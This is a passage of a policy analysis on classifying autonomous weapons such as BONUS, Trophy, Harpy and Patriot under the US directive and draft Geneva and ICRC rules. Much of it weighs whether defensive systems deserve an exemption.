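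Under the directive, the classification of BONUS can change from one fire mission to the next. This matches the risk fairly well, because the shell is most likely to hit the wrong vehicle when nobody has seen a target. But the Pentagon has to decide whether a senior review is needed before it fields the shell, when no one knows what gunners will aim at. The maker of a shell that searches for targets could avoid the review by promising that crews will fire only at known targets, while recommending the shell in its sales brochure for targets whose position is uncertain.

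The Geneva description avoids that problem because BONUS can find and attack objects within a category whether or not anyone has spotted a tank. A government that wanted to exempt its shells could still argue that a column under observation is a "specific group of targets". The Chair's statement would count against this argument, but it explains the text and is not part of it.

The CBU-105 would probably fall outside the ICRC's ban on targeting people, although its maker added small penetrators partly to hit people near a target vehicle. The ban covers weapons designed or used to target humans directly, but the bomb's sensors cannot detect a person, and a vehicle would trigger every shot. Its effect on bystanders would therefore remain a matter of proportionality.

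ALMA is the hardest of the five to classify permanently because its users can change the value of each class of target and retrain the recogniser. A drone that attacks only armoured vehicles in the morning could have a class for people by the evening. The ICRC's proposal covers this by banning autonomous weapons that are used against people as well as those designed for it. The December draft also called for a legal check of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies or selects targets. Scaleout wants to release several new versions in a day, and few armies have enough lawyers and test engineers to review each one. The draft's rule would therefore either slow the updates or require somebody to argue that they were not significant.

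### Should defensive systems be exempt?

Armies have good reasons for treating active protection differently. There is little time to react, the target is plainly military, the interceptor works close to the vehicle, and the people who switch it on are inside and share the consequences. Requiring a person to approve each shot would get tank crews killed without obviously saving anyone else.

The objection is that "defensive" describes how a weapon is used, not the weapon itself. A tank with Trophy switched on may be leading an assault on a town. Harpy could count as defensive if an army uses it to destroy a radar that guides missiles towards the army's base. Humanitarian law does not distinguish between offence and defence. If a treaty exempted "defensive systems", manufacturers would have a strong incentive to call their products defensive.

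The objection is sound against an exemption based on the label alone. It is weaker against the American exemption, which sets several narrower conditions. Harpy would not qualify, because it does not intercept an attack and is not supervised. Some of the conditions also describe what the machine does. Trophy's computer, for example, fires only at an object whose predicted path ends at the vehicle, whether the tank is attacking a town or parked in a depot. An inspector could test for that feature, but not for an intention to defend.

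Other conditions are much looser. For example, the directive does not say how far "local" extends. Trophy's interceptor reaches about 10 metres, so it covers roughly 300 square metres. A Patriot battery that engages targets 30 kilometres away (an assumed figure) covers about 2,800 square kilometres, some nine million times as much. Both can defend a crewed site or vehicle, and both have operators who can intervene. The Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 were supervised and were defending against what looked like incoming missiles, so weapons that meet the present conditions can still kill friendly airmen.

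The directive also gives no numerical definition of "time-critical." If Trophy engages both grenades and slow drones, the exemption covers the whole system, including shots that a person would have time to veto.

The extension to uncrewed vehicles weakens the case further. Bystanders face the same interceptor fragments whether or not the vehicle has a crew. On a tank, the risk of a needless shot may be acceptable because a rocket that gets through could kill the crew. A rocket that hits an uncrewed vehicle costs only money, unless nearby soldiers depend on the vehicle for protection.

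The effect of an exemption also depends on which rules it removes. The American one removes a single procedure and leaves the rules on testing, law and human judgement in place. Excluding defensive systems from the Geneva description would remove them from the entire instrument, including the limits on area and duration that suit them best. The September text makes no such exclusion, since the Chair has stated that purpose and main function do not matter, but negotiators could still add one.

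Trophy could probably meet the measures in the December draft. A commander is responsible for its use, and its targets are military objects. The crew can set zones and switch it off, and its few interceptors limit the number of engagements. The draft did not clearly provide for a perimeter that moves with the tank, but negotiators could fix that by adding a sentence.

Governments that own such systems may fear that negotiators will later tighten the rules, for example by restoring the requirement for people to review each target. An exception from that one requirement would address this fear. It would cover weapons that intercept objects already on course to hit what they protect, within a stated distance and when there is too little time for a veto. Trophy's burst of penetrators would qualify against a grenade. Its new interceptor drones, which fly farther and chase slower targets, would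 have to qualify separately.
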